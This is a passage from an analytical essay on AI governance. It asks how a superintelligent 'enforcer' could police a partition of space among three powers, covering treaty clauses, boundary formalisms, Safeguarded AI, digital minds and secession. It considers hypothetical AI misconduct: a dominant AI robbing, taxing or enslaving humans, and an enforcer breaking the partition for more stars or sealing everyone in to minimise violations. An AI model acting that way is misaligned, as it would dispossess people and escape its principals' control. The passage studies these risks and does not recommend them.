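Powerful AIs might respect each other's property without an enforcer because fighting would use up resources. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives reasons to doubt that the same rules would protect human property. Two AIs can agree to leave each other's resources alone without including people who could do little to resist. Other AIs wouldn't necessarily see an AI that took human property as a thief, just as a farmer's neighbours don't see him as a thief for taking eggs from his hens.

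Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic about including people, for a time. They doubt that rights against harm would make either side safe, because such rights help one side only by making the other worse off, and humans can't credibly promise to honour them as AIs grow more capable. They would instead give AIs rights to own property, trade and sue, and argue that people will have something valuable to trade for longer than many expect. Their argument is weaker once AIs can do everything better and more cheaply than people, which is roughly the situation in which partition would have to hold.

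A single dominant AI might still leave people alive and working for selfish reasons. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, compares such an AI to a ruler who taxes his subjects because robbing them would leave less to take later. Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything once, T what it can collect in tax every period, and s what it can collect in each later period if it has already seized everything. With d as the weight it puts on the next period, it prefers to tax if

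d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes as long as d is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan.

The result requires T to be larger than s, which means the AI must gain more from taxing people than it could get after robbing them. If it could replace them with machines that used the same land and energy to produce 50 per period, d would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible however patient the AI is. Thompson replies that even a superior AI might leave mining or other simple work to people and save its own computing power for harder problems. That works only if keeping people alive takes fewer resources than building machines to do the same work, and easy copying makes this doubtful.

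He also considers a case where people can flee to a rival AI, which would push each AI to take less. In his last case, an AI gets only one chance to take what people have, and they produce barely enough for themselves unless it pays in advance. He expects people to fare worse as their position weakens, and he accepts that even slavery is consistent with an AI wanting to keep its workers productive. No one has a secure share in any of these cases. If A's AI became dominant and taxed C, C would live on whatever A's AI found profitable to leave it.

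AIs might also respect human property because their makers trained them to obey the law. People could then keep what they own even if they had nothing to offer in return. But every party's AI would need that training, and would need to keep obeying the law even when its owner had much to gain from breaking it. Such AIs would share the kind of value a thin target requires, even if no single machine enforced it.

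### When the claim holds

Not every division of resources strictly needs a separate enforcer. Well-defended neighbours could hold their shares if they already occupied them, attackers couldn't easily wreck them, and nobody grew fast enough to overwhelm the rest. A few parties on one planet could rely on reciprocity if they could detect cheating quickly and no one could win with a single attack. AIs that could read one another's promises and make them binding might not need a separate enforcer even when power was shifting, although they would still need a common rule.

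These conditions would probably be hardest to meet soon after the first superintelligences appear. Most of space would be unclaimed, power might shift within months, and nobody would have had time to build hidden reserves or learn to verify another AI's code. The parties might therefore need an enforcer most at the start and be able to retire it later. But a party with locust-like values would make reciprocity fail at any time.

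Strong defences and mutual threats come closest to working without any common rule, since each party only has to want to keep what it has. But they do nothing to prevent a hell polis.

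## What the enforcer has to value

A, B and C can't avoid arguing about the enforcer's values by building one that has none. A thermostat can apply a temperature setting without values because it reads one number whose meaning nobody disputes, but an enforcer applying their treaty has to decide whether a convoy is an invasion and how sure it must be before it fires. It can avoid favouring any of the three parties, but it must prefer some outcomes to others, or it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

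### Mistakes in both directions

Suppose the enforcer sees a new plant in C's share that may be making illegal weapons. Destroying an innocent plant does harm W, and leaving a real weapons plant alone does harm M. If p is the chance that the plant is illegal, destroying it does less expected harm than leaving it alone when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·W, which means

p > W/(W + M).

Suppose that 1,000 suspicious plants appear over a century, each with a 5 percent chance of being illegal. An enforcer that counts a missed weapons plant as 9 times as bad as a wrongful strike acts only when the chance that a plant is illegal is above 10 percent. It leaves all 1,000 alone, including about 50 that make weapons. An enforcer that counts a missed plant as 99 times as bad acts above 1 percent, so it destroys all 1,000, including about 950 innocent ones. Both enforcers have the same treaty and the same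 evidence. Inspections would settle many of these cases, but some doubt would remain. A rule to act only on certainty also weighs the two errors, since it treats a wrongful strike as infinitely worse than a missed plant. The parties will disagree about the ratio, and C will probably want a high bar for its own plants and a low one for A's.

The enforcer also has to value the partition more than anything else it could do. Suppose it values keeping the partition at 99 and each star it could put to some other use, such as running more computers for itself, at 1. It would break the partition as soon as it could take 100 stars, and a single galaxy contains far more than that. If it valued the partition at a million instead, it would still break it for enough stars. The enforcer is safe only if it wants nothing else, or if the total value it places on everything else, however much of it there is,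 stays below the value it places on the partition.

### A written code, or a court

If the parties write the rules, the enforcer needs no values beyond obedience to handle the cases they foresee. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests settling the hardest of these cases in the treaty itself. For example, if China refused to join a treaty that protected Taiwan, the parties might write in an exception, though the author would regret it. The exception would specify what the enforcer should do about Taiwan, but it would record a bargain between the powers and give no guidance about any other island.

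The same proposal gives the enforcer duties that no list of cases could cover, such as preventing extortion in negotiations. In the author's example, the United States threatens that Americans will draw a series of pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. The drawings wouldn't cross a border or damage property. To forbid this threat but allow a threat to raise tariffs, the enforcer needs a view about which kinds of pressure are fair.

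The duty to block premature claims to space is even harder to apply. The author imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other major powers parts of Canada and gets the rest of the Milky Way. He would treat that treaty as illegitimate today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not know how much they were giving up. Both objections also apply to the treaty that A, B and C are about to sign. An enforcer that took these objections seriously might refuse to enforce the partition that its makers designed it to protect.

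The enforcer could instead do whatever a court tells it. It would then need to know which body is the court, which may be unclear after a coup or a disputed appointment. It would also need a default action and a view of which errors are worse, because it may have to act before the court can rule. A ballistic missile crosses between continents in about half an hour. The hardest case is a corrupt ruling, such as when A bribes three of five judges to order the enforcer to hand C's share to A. If the enforcer obeys, C's share depends on the judges' honesty, and their values govern everyone. To refuse, it would need its own standard for judging the ruling.

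As an alternative to a court, the author suggests a fair bargain that weighs the powers by how much power they have, though he says the instruction would need to be better specified. At 40, 40 and 20 percent, A and B together would have four times as much say as C in every doubtful case. If A outgrew B by a factor of 77, as in the earlier example, A would have nearly all the say. A commenter on the post raised the broader concern that powerful actors have rarely deferred to impartial judges, although people with little stake in a dispute are not hard to find, and that even a perfectly aligned AI might not judge better than those people.

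### Six clauses

The values that an enforcer needs could still fit on one page. A thin target for A, B and C might read as follows.

1. No party may attack another, threaten to attack it, or enter its share without its consent.
2. No party may hold weapons above a fixed cap, or be able to exceed the cap before the enforcer can stop it.
3. No party may settle or claim anything outside its share without a licence.
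4. No party may build an agent that could defeat or evade the enforcer, unless that agent will also keep these clauses.
5. The enforcer may use its power only to uphold the other clauses and to protect its ability to do so, and it must use the least force that will work.
6. In a doubtful case, the enforcer follows a procedure that the parties have agreed. Until that produces an answer, it prevents only harm that nobody could undo.

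The enforcer has to use judgement to apply clause 1, starting with the word "attack". A could build solar collectors inside its own share that block the sunlight to C's planets, and C's people would freeze even though nothing had entered C's share. If this is an attack, the enforcer has to know how much sunlight C can demand, because every collector casts some shadow. Other things cross borders without anyone minding. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue with David Dalrymple about defining such borders, asked how much of a toxin one person may give another before it becomes a violation. The carbon dioxide in someone's breath is presumably fine, but a lot of alcohol may not be. A, B and C would face the same question about dust, radio signals and software. "Threat" is also hard to define, since a fleet on exercise near the border can frighten C more than an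 angry speech. "Consent" is unclear when C has two governments and one of them invites A's army in.

The clause doesn't mention persons, but the enforcer also has to decide what a person is before it can tell which party, if any, has broken it. Suppose a software mind in C's share copies itself onto a computer in B's share and asks for protection. If the mind is a person, it is a refugee. If it isn't, B may be keeping something that belongs to C, or C may have planted a program in B's machines.

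The difficult word in clause 2 is "weapons". Anything that can launch a probe at 80 percent of the speed of light can also bombard a planet. If launchers count as weapons, the cap may rule out settling space, but if they don't, it hardly limits anything. The enforcer would need to decide how many launchers count as one warship, and the right number depends on what each owner would do with them.

Clause 3 relies on the enforcer knowing who owns what. After 10,000 years, the inhabitants of A's share may have split into two camps that both claim to be A. A star's owner may have died without an heir. If the parties fail to agree on a licence for stars that nobody has reached, they have no obvious fallback. A commenter on the 2025 post thought that on Earth the fallback could be current property rights without war, but found it hard to name an equivalent for unclaimed space.

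A wide reading of clause 4 would forbid a great deal, including strong encryption, because it helps people evade the enforcer. It would also forbid a defence pact between B and C that might be able to defeat the enforcer, even though neither party has built a machine. A narrow reading would let B and C build the parts of a rival separately and connect them on the last day. The word "ability" in clause 5 can also be read too widely or too narrowly. An enforcer could argue that controlling what schools teach about it protects its ability to keep the peace. On a strict reading, it couldn't warn C about an epidemic it noticed while looking for weapons.

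Clause 6 helps only if the enforcer recognises when it is in doubt. An enforcer that is always confident will never ask anyone, and one that doubts everything will act too slowly to protect anyone. It also has to decide which harms are irreversible, which certainly include a death and might include ten lost years of growth.

The clauses can also conflict. To stop a forbidden AI inside A's share, the enforcer has to enter it and perhaps kill the guards. The enforcer therefore needs to rank the clauses by priority, and A will dislike a ranking that puts clause 4 above clause 1.

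### Results to pursue and limits to respect

An enforcer can aim for a world with as few violations of the clauses as possible, or it can treat the clauses as limits on its own conduct. These two readings of the same clauses lead to very different behaviour.

Suppose the enforcer's goal is to minimise the number of border violations. If each of the three parties has a 1 percent chance per year of violating a border, the enforcer can expect 30 violations over the next 1,000 years. It could prevent them all by entering each share once, destroying every vehicle and sealing the people inside for good. That would take three violations to prevent 30. If it shoots down everything that tries to leave, it may not have to enter any share. And if bodies count as borders, it does best by locking each person alone in a room, which would end border violations but leave people able to do very little.

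Giving extra weight to the enforcer's own violations doesn't solve this. With a weight above 10 on each, sealing everyone in is no longer worthwhile over 1,000 years. But over a million years the enforcer expects 30,000 violations, so the weight would have to be above 10,000, and a longer future would need a larger one.

Dalrymple's first sketch of a night watchman, which *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes from August 2022, gives each citizen a score of zero if nobody violates their boundaries and a negative score if somebody does, with a further loss if they lack basic access to natural resources. The watchman tries to raise the lowest score, which prevents it from ruining one person for the sake of small benefits to many. But it would impose a violation of severity 9 on a billion people if that were the only way to spare one person a violation of severity 10, because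 the lowest score would rise from −10 to −9. Someone alone in a sealed room with enough supplies might also score a perfect zero. The post disagrees with telling an AI to minimise violations and promises an alternative.

Nozick had drawn this distinction in 1974. A state that violates some people's rights to reduce the total number of violations follows what he called a "utilitarianism of rights". He argued instead that rights are side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights.

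An enforcer with only limits on its own conduct would be useless, because it could respect every border by doing nothing. It also needs a duty to act, and limits on how it may carry out that duty.

| The enforcer's rule | A's army enters C's share | Sealing everyone in would prevent all future wars |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the number of border violations | Stops the army | Seals everyone in |
| Never violate a border | May do nothing | Refuses |
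| Stop violations, using force only against those committing them | Stops the army, inside A's share if necessary | Refuses |

The last rule seems the best of the three, but the parties still have to choose how much risk to bystanders the enforcer may accept, perhaps one in a thousand or one in a million. If it may never risk harming a bystander, it can't shoot down a missile, because the debris might hit someone. The parties also have to decide whether the enforcer may ever break these limits. If someone in A's share were about to set off a bubble that would destroy all matter it met, few people would want the enforcer to spare innocent guards who stood in its way. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

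### Attempts to state the minimum in mathematics

Several researchers have tried to define borders precisely enough for a machine to check. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Critch (2022) began with a gap in bargaining theory, which usually treats each side's fallback as fixed. In practice, one side can often ruin the other's fallback during the talks unless something protects it, as a home does for someone who walks out of a negotiation. Critch uses "boundary" for anything that separates a living system from its surroundings, from a cell membrane to a national border.

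In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he splits the world into an interior, a boundary that senses, a boundary that acts, and everything outside. Write I, S, O and E for their states now, and I′ and O′ for the interior and the acting boundary a moment later. Infiltration is then the mutual information

Mut((I′, O′); E | I, O, S),

added up or averaged over time. It measures, in bits, how much the outside tells an observer about what happens next inside, once the observer already knows the state of the interior and the boundary. A perfect boundary has zero infiltration, and zero leakage in the other direction.

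Suppose A's agents tunnel into C's share on a random half of all nights, and C's interior looks different the day after they do. C's border posts register nothing, so infiltration is one bit per night. If the agents walk through the posts instead, the posts register them, and infiltration is zero. An army that drove through the posts in daylight would also score zero by this measure alone. Critch's definition of a living system excludes this case by also requiring the system to keep making decisions that preserve itself, which C could not do after a conquest.

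He also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA, each acts on its own decision rule, so neither violates the other. This gives "consent" a technical meaning, but a superhuman persuader might meet that definition by getting C's government to open its border through its own normal procedures. In the dialogue, Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who agrees to surgery. An enforcer that protected skin but ignored consent would stop the surgeon. He hoped Critch's proposed rules for asking and giving permission would solve this, but he couldn't yet see how to write the mathematics.

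A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that a human body has a fairly obvious edge, but people choose the boundaries of property and of self-governing communities, and these vary with law and custom. This matters even more for a partition, because A, B and C chose all of their borders, so no measurement of the world would reveal them. They would have to write the map into the target.

In December 2022, Dalrymple (davidad) proposed a whole system around such a minimum in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Its central claim is the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, where "deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable features of possible futures, perhaps boundary violations, such that keeping all of them close to zero makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely. It also holds that available technology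 could keep them there. The motive, given in *Safety First*, is that an AI might prevent active harm without understanding everything that people value.

The architecture would work roughly as follows.

1. AI systems help people build a scientific model of the world that the people themselves understand.
2. Other AI systems help the people who have a stake in the outcome to express their wishes in the language of that model.
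3. The system searches for plans, and a bargaining procedure chooses one that no alternative would improve for everybody.
4. A checker looks for a mathematical proof that the plan meets the safety conditions, even if the model is somewhat wrong.
5. Representatives review the plan before anyone puts it into effect, and it runs for a limited time, perhaps some decades.

Dalrymple wanted the safety conditions to limit the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before. They would not need to capture all human values. He compared them to laws, which reduce harm by setting clear limits. While the system was still building its infrastructure, its score would depend only on the effects of its own actions, so an early watchman would have little reason to lock people up to keep them from harming one another.

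These conditions would leave out a lot. According to *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, a system built on boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. A sceptic in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubted that any finite list of duties would ensure existential safety. Another reader objected that a system capable enough to find plans that meet the conditions would also be good at finding plans that meet them as written but defeat their purpose.

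In March 2024 Dalrymple called the 2022 draft largely outdated because his thesis for Safeguarded AI had superseded it. He was then leading that programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a checker of this kind. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had dropped a planned team to train specialised AI for this work because general AI systems had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills.

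By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Ammann, and Dalrymple had become an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, an account of the programme's aims, Ammann considers timely international agreement on such a checker less likely than before. The programme now builds tools for proving that software and other systems meet their specifications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million and cybersecurity as the first focus. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a provably secure firewall. A firewall also guards a boundary, but its owner decides where the boundary runs, so the disputes over persons and consent hardly arise.

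Better proof tools could make it much easier to check that an enforcer follows its clauses, but they would not choose the clauses. Ammann writes that as checking grows, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences. If a proof showed that the enforcer wrongly destroys at most one plant in a thousand, C would still have to decide whether to accept that rate.

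### Nozick's framework and the Archipelago

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* ends with a framework in which communities may run themselves by rules that no libertarian would accept, as long as people can leave. A small central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle disputes that they could not settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick recognised that children complicate this, since someone has to make sure they learn about the alternatives. He set aside the problem of controlling an authority powerful enough to do all this.

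The blogger Scott Alexander worked out a similar design in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), in which the central authority gradually gains more powers. He imagines that a wizard reveals a new group of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, feminists, libertarians and dieters all start communities with their own rules. The wizard bans war and sets up a united government, UniGov, with an army that all the communities pay for. UniGov then stops pollution that harms other islands. Next it bans "memetic contamination", which means broadcasting media to communities that want to avoid it. It guarantees free movement and destroys any city that coerces people to stay. Because a child may not know that leaving is possible, it also passes strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every child. Finally, it charges higher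 taxes to people who raise their children in a high-tax community with good schools and then move away to avoid paying for the schooling of other people's children.

Alexander still says that UniGov does very little, apart from its work on children and taxes. Several of its duties follow from clause 1 once someone asks what counts as an attack. If A can attack C by blocking its light with solar collectors, pollution can be an attack too. If software can take over C's machines, perhaps propaganda can take over C's people. Alexander distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which covers violence and theft, from a loose one that includes indirect damage to a culture. He warns that the loose principle brings back the old fights over how other people should live. His ban on memetic contamination applies something like the loose principle between communities, but each community can be as strict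 or loose as it likes inside its own borders.

Alexander imagines that the inhabitants of the Archipelago want peace and are also intensely patriotic about UniGov, because it protects their differences from the pressure to conform. A, B and C could sign their treaty without any such loyalty. UniGov also airlifts a daughter out of a community she wants to leave, whereas an enforcer with only the six clauses would treat the same rescue as an unlawful entry into her parents' share.

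## What each owner may do inside a share

The six clauses protect A, B and C from one another, but they don't protect the people inside a share from their own government. If A's government enslaved half its population, the enforcer would not act, because no army would have crossed a border and no illegal weapon would have appeared. Many people who favor partition would want an exception for such cases, and each exception adds to what the enforcer has to value. Some exceptions would help keep the peace between the parties, while others would only improve life inside the shares, by a standard the parties would first have to agree on.

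### Cruelty

Under the least restrictive rule, the enforcer ignores how an owner treats the minds in its share. A stricter rule sets a minimum standard that applies everywhere, such as the ban on astronomical suffering in Forethought's code for probes. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* leaves ordinary murders to national governments but would have the enforcer prevent genocide, so its peacekeeping extends inside national borders.

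The case for a floor rests mostly on scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so A's 40 percent is 8 billion. If A used a thousandth of its share to torment minds, that would be 8 million galaxies. The victims could not bargain for better terms, because A would create them after the treaty and control everything they could do. If A's stars were easy to defend, outsiders could not rescue the victims either.

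A minimum standard for the treatment of digital minds needs inspectors, because cruelty to them would be hard to see from outside. Forethought points out that, from space, a computer running minds in bliss probably looks much like one running copies of a particular person. A computer full of minds in agony would presumably look the same. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that society should be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house such minds, including privately owned computers, through something like child protection services. It also warns that encryption might make some things easier to hide. The inspector could be an AI that forgets what it sees, like the one proposed for weapons searches, with public source code that all parties could check.

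Clause 4 already has the enforcer audit computers for rival AIs, which weakens the privacy objection to these inspections. But checking whether a system is in pain is different from checking whether it could defeat the enforcer, and there is no accepted test for pain in software. The victim's consent doesn't settle the matter, because an owner could design minds that agree to be miserable. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making minds that will probably suffer, even ones that would be glad to exist. They would let a contented digital actor play a character in pain, unless the performance created a second mind inside the actor that really suffered. To apply that rule, the enforcer would need a theory of which computations produce feelings.

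A may object to a floor without wanting to be cruel. The argument for a floor is that outsiders cannot tolerate what happens inside a share, and people say this about many things. B may believe that raising children without religion harms them more than any pain, and C may regard farming animals as torture. Suppose each party lists the ten practices it finds most intolerable, and no practice appears on two lists. If the enforcer bans only what appears on all three lists, it bans nothing. If it bans everything on any list, it bans 30 practices, and all three parties live under a mixture of their moralities, which is close to the merged target they wanted to avoid.

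Real lists would probably overlap on a few items, such as mass torture, and a unanimity rule would limit the floor to those items. But a party planning to build a hell polis would veto the ban, so a floor has the best chance if the parties settle it before any of them has such plans. An early floor could also contain moral mistakes. One written in 1700 might have banned blasphemy everywhere and left slavery alone. Forethought warns that a code that covers too much and is hard to change could block moral progress, while rogue actors could get around one that covers too little. B could also pay A to refrain from cruelty, which would not require a floor.

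### Children, copies and new kinds of mind

The least demanding rule about newcomers gives each party a fixed percentage forever, however many people it contains. Anyone who thinks every person has an equal claim will object, because each of C's people would have less as their numbers grew. The more demanding rule makes shares proportional to population. Suppose A and B have 4 billion members each and C has 2 billion, matching their starting shares of 40, 40 and 20 percent. C's members are software and can copy themselves.

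| Times C has doubled | Members of C (billions) | C's share by headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 16 | 67% |
| 4 | 32 | 80% |

After the third doubling, C outnumbers A and B together. If the parties also vote by headcount on doubtful cases under clause 6, C then decides what the treaty means. Ordinary births would have the same effect more slowly. If A's and B's populations stayed constant and C's grew by 1 percent a year, C would outnumber the two combined in 140 years.

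A and B would start copying too. If each party keeps adding members as long as another one wins more resources than it uses, the contest has the same form as the race for a galaxy, and three equal parties spend two thirds of everything on it. The parties would choose minds that are loyal and need few resources, and nothing in the contest rewards making them happy. This makes the spending harder to defend on the grounds that more happy lives make the world better.

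Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The usual proposal is to count all the copies of a person as one holder. If a member of C makes three copies, the four of them have one vote and one portion, which they must divide among themselves. Even if C ran 16 billion minds, it would still have 2 billion holders and a 20 percent share. Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for this approach, since the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities in the same way.

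However, copies grow apart, and after a century of separate lives the four may agree on almost nothing. C could also avoid the rule by building new minds that are not copies of anyone but always side with C. The rule would therefore have to cover any way of making voters that is faster, cheaper or more predictable than raising children, and the enforcer would have to investigate how every new mind came to exist.

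*Ideas wanted*, a post on LessWrong, asked how democracy could survive if human minds ran as software and anyone could copy themselves repeatedly. A commenter argued that licensing copies would either leave most minds as copies without a vote or create a huge illegal population hiding from a brutal government. The commenter compared licensing to enforcing copyright on sentient beings, but also expected unrestricted copying to end in catastrophe. Counting a person and their copies as one holder avoids the illegal population because it doesn't forbid copying, but it still leaves most minds with a tiny fraction of a vote.

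Some digital minds might have a stronger claim to resources than people do. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence" could arise because large numbers of these minds might together benefit enormously. In their later propositions, they imagine giving 99.99 percent of resources to the minds that benefit from them most and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would find this almost as good as giving those minds everything. An ordinary human might find it at least 90 percent as good as humans keeping everything, because 0.01 percent would still be astronomical wealth. A, B and C could adopt a milder version by setting aside a tenth of all resources for future minds, which would cut their shares to 36, 36 and 18 percent. Someone, probably the enforcer, would have to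 hold the reserve until those minds existed.

### The right to leave

Even if the enforcer can't judge how people live inside a share, it could ensure that they can leave. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an essay on Scott Alexander's Archipelago, treats the right of exit as the core protection and warns that its absence could allow slavery and the oppression of minorities. Guaranteeing exit requires much less of the enforcer than a general minimum standard, because the enforcer doesn't have to judge which way of life is better. The blog Survey & Range, which traces the archipelago idea back through Nozick and Kukathas's *Liberal Archipelago*, still finds that the need for consent greatly complicates the idea.

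A right to leave is of little use if the owner controls the roads, so someone has to protect people on their way out. This requires an exception to clause 1. People also have to know that they may leave. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, UniGov sends every child a teacher who describes the other communities and explains how to reach the nearest embassy. People also need somewhere to go, since communities may turn newcomers away. Alexander solves this with a capital that has promised to admit anyone. In a partition of space, this would mean a fourth share run by the enforcer, so the enforcer would govern people as well as borders.

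The parties would also have to decide what members take with them when they leave. If they take nothing, an owner can stop them from leaving by keeping them poor. If each takes an equal portion of the owner's share, A can grow by recruiting. If 500 million of C's 2 billion members moved to A, C would fall from 20 percent to 15 and A would rise to 45. C might reasonably see a recruitment campaign as an attack on its share.

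The right to leave protects digital minds less well, and the people least able to use it would be those in the greatest danger. A digital mind leaves by sending a copy, and its owner could let the copy go and keep the original. An owner could also design minds that never want to leave, however badly it treats them. Distance would make the right nearly useless to anyone living in another galaxy.

A strict religious community would object that outside teachers undermine the upbringing it set up its share to protect. Its members could add that they signed a treaty about borders, and that this rule puts one of the enforcer's officials in every school.

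### Selling a share

The least restrictive rule lets owners sell whatever they like, and the enforcer protects the buyer. In *AI 2040*, which is presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, people can trade their claims on galaxies for assets on Earth. A stricter rule makes shares inalienable, so owners can use them but not sell them or give them away.

Letting owners sell their shares freely could leave a few people with nearly everything, even if nobody cheats. Suppose ten billion people start with two galaxies each, and every year 1 percent of those who still own theirs sell them to a small group of buyers. If the sellers never earn enough to buy back in, about 1 in 150 original owners will still have their galaxies after 500 years. Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the state gave citizens vouchers for shares in its companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply,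 and within a decade a few people controlled much of the country's industry.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends property rights and freedom of contract against such fears. It draws a comparison with Marx, who saw wages under pressure and capital accumulating, and predicted a crisis. LawAI argues that he was wrong because the liberal institutions that helped produce industrial growth also steered countries away from the worst outcomes. Wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, and political power is more widely spread.

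LawAI counts democratic government among those institutions. Governments taxed and regulated factory owners, and voters could remove those governments. A thin enforcer could not tax or regulate owners and would protect a buyer's title indefinitely, so the comparison is only weak reassurance about shares that nobody can tax. It better supports free sale inside a share that has an ordinary government.

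A ban on sale would block some trades that both sides want. Countries already accept this for a few things, including human organs and, in the United States, future Social Security benefits. Owners could still sell what their galaxies produce. The enforcer would have to watch for disguised sales, such as 10,000-year leases.

Sales between the parties can also affect the peace, depending on the size of the enforcer. If the enforcer can beat A, B and C together, sales matter little, because they leave the parties' combined resources unchanged. If it can beat only one party at its original size, a sale by C to A could make A too strong for it. A ban on sales would guard against this. It would also leave owners with less to offer a blackmailer, and the enforcer wouldn't have to decide whether C sold its stars or surrendered them under threat.

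### Threats and persuasion

A rule that covers only ships, weapons and other objects crossing a border would miss much of what one party can do to another. Suppose A threatens to create a trillion suffering minds inside its own share unless B hands over 90 stars. Nothing crosses the border, but if B would give up 100 stars to prevent the suffering, it is tempted to give in. A can then make the same threat again. B could commit to never giving in, which would remove A's reason to threaten it, but A might create the minds anyway to frighten C.

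Clause 1 forbids threats to attack, and the parties could extend it to threats of this kind. The enforcer would then have to tell a threat from a plan. A could say that it intends to build these minds next year for its own reasons, but is willing to discuss other uses of the computers. One test is whether A would go ahead if it knew that B would never pay. A superintelligence might be able to answer that, but A would dispute the answer. Banning the act itself would be simpler, because A's threat is empty if the enforcer will stop A from carrying it out. So the parties have a reason to set a narrow floor against mass suffering even if none of them sympathizes with the victims.

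Persuasion is harder to limit, because trade and friendship depend on it. A commenter under the 2025 post worried that one great power could order a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture, and doubted that the enforcer could separate legitimate from illegitimate influence without making lasting mistakes. Suppose A's broadcasts persuade 1 percent of the people in C who still oppose joining A each month. Within six years most of C's people favour joining, and C's government requests this through its normal procedures, which counts as consent under the clauses.

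Alexander's ban on memetic contamination would let each community set its own limits, so a community that wants to live without modern technology could keep out all televisions. He illustrates the need for the ban with a cigarette billboard, which injures nobody but leads more people to smoke. Bostrom and Shulman suggest narrower limits aimed at extreme persuasion by AI. People could deal with highly persuasive AIs only through special interfaces or guardian AIs, and governments could restrict the strongest abilities until better defences exist.

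Supporters of free speech would object to letting an owner control every message that enters its share. A tyrant would use that control to hide the existence of the embassies. The right to exclude outside influence therefore conflicts with the right to leave, and the enforcer would need to know which comes first. Alexander puts the right to leave first, since no community may refuse the teacher.

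### Secession and civil war

The clauses also assume that each share has one owner, but a province of C could declare independence and C could send in its army. Another commenter under the 2025 post asked what the enforcer would do if a state began killing a regional ethnic group and the group tried to secede, and whether it would let other powers step in. If the enforcer always backs the existing government, it props up tyrants against their own people, although the post calls for it to stop authoritarian governments from using AI to entrench themselves. If it backs whoever holds the capital, it rewards coups. If it lets any province leave with its portion of the resources, A can weaken C by funding separatist movements.

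If a share breaks up, the enforcer can keep the peace between shares without choosing a winner, as long as it applies the share's old limits to all the pieces combined. The earlier enforcer, with 1.5 units at nine times the parties' quality, can beat any force smaller than 4.5 units. If A split into three states and each claimed a full allowance of one unit, the parties would have five units in total, enough to defeat the enforcer if they combined. The three states must therefore divide A's single unit.

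If A splits, the resulting parties must also divide A's vote, just as copies must share one. Otherwise, parties would have an incentive to split to gain votes. When the United States admitted the Dakota Territory as two states in 1889, the region got four senators instead of two.

This requires rules that can identify a successor. The 2025 post recommends that the procedure for changing the enforcer's duties not name the United States or China, because they might not be important in 10 or 100 years. It compares a clause that did to an old treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican. But a treaty about shares has to identify who owns them. It could name the first owners and add a procedure for recognising their successors, perhaps a vote of the people living in the share. A vote would again raise the question of who counts as a person.

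A persecuted minority would want more than neutrality, but almost every existing government would object to a general right of secession, including many whose own countries gained independence by seceding.

### Which additions keep the peace

| Issue | What keeping the peace requires | What depends on moral conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | A ban on suffering that an owner could use for blackmail | A ban on cruelty that threatens no other party |
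| New claimants | Fixed shares and votes for each party, whatever its headcount | Resources and votes for every new person or mind |
| Leaving | Very little | A protected way out, and a place to go |
| Sale | A ban on transfers under threat, and a limit on any owner who could outgrow the enforcer | A ban on sales that leave people poor |
| Persuasion | Early limits on superhuman persuasion across borders | Protection for a culture that wants to stay as it is |
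| Secession | One arms cap and one vote for all successors to divide | Help for a persecuted minority |

The additions in the middle column would make the target longer, but most concern power, and A, B and C all have selfish reasons to want them. To adopt the right-hand column, the parties would have to agree on what suffering is, who counts as a person and when a choice is free. An enforcer that leaves these questions alone can be quite limited, but it would also allow things that most people find monstrous.

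The line between the columns can move. If B would sooner go to war than live beside a torture state, a floor removes a cause of war. Once an enforcer can beat everyone, B can no longer go to war over this, so its conviction counts mainly during negotiations, when B can still refuse to sign. B might then get its floor while C, which cares just as sincerely about banning animal farming, does not get that ban, because B has twice the resources to bargain with.

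The hardest case is a hell polis that makes no demands or threats, stays within its arms cap and lets no one in or out. A, B and C don't need to forbid it to keep the peace. If its owner received a share under terms that allow this, the enforcer would defend the polis against anyone who tried to free the victims. A party that finds this unacceptable has to get the others to agree to a moral rule against it before signing.

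## Trusting and limiting the enforcer

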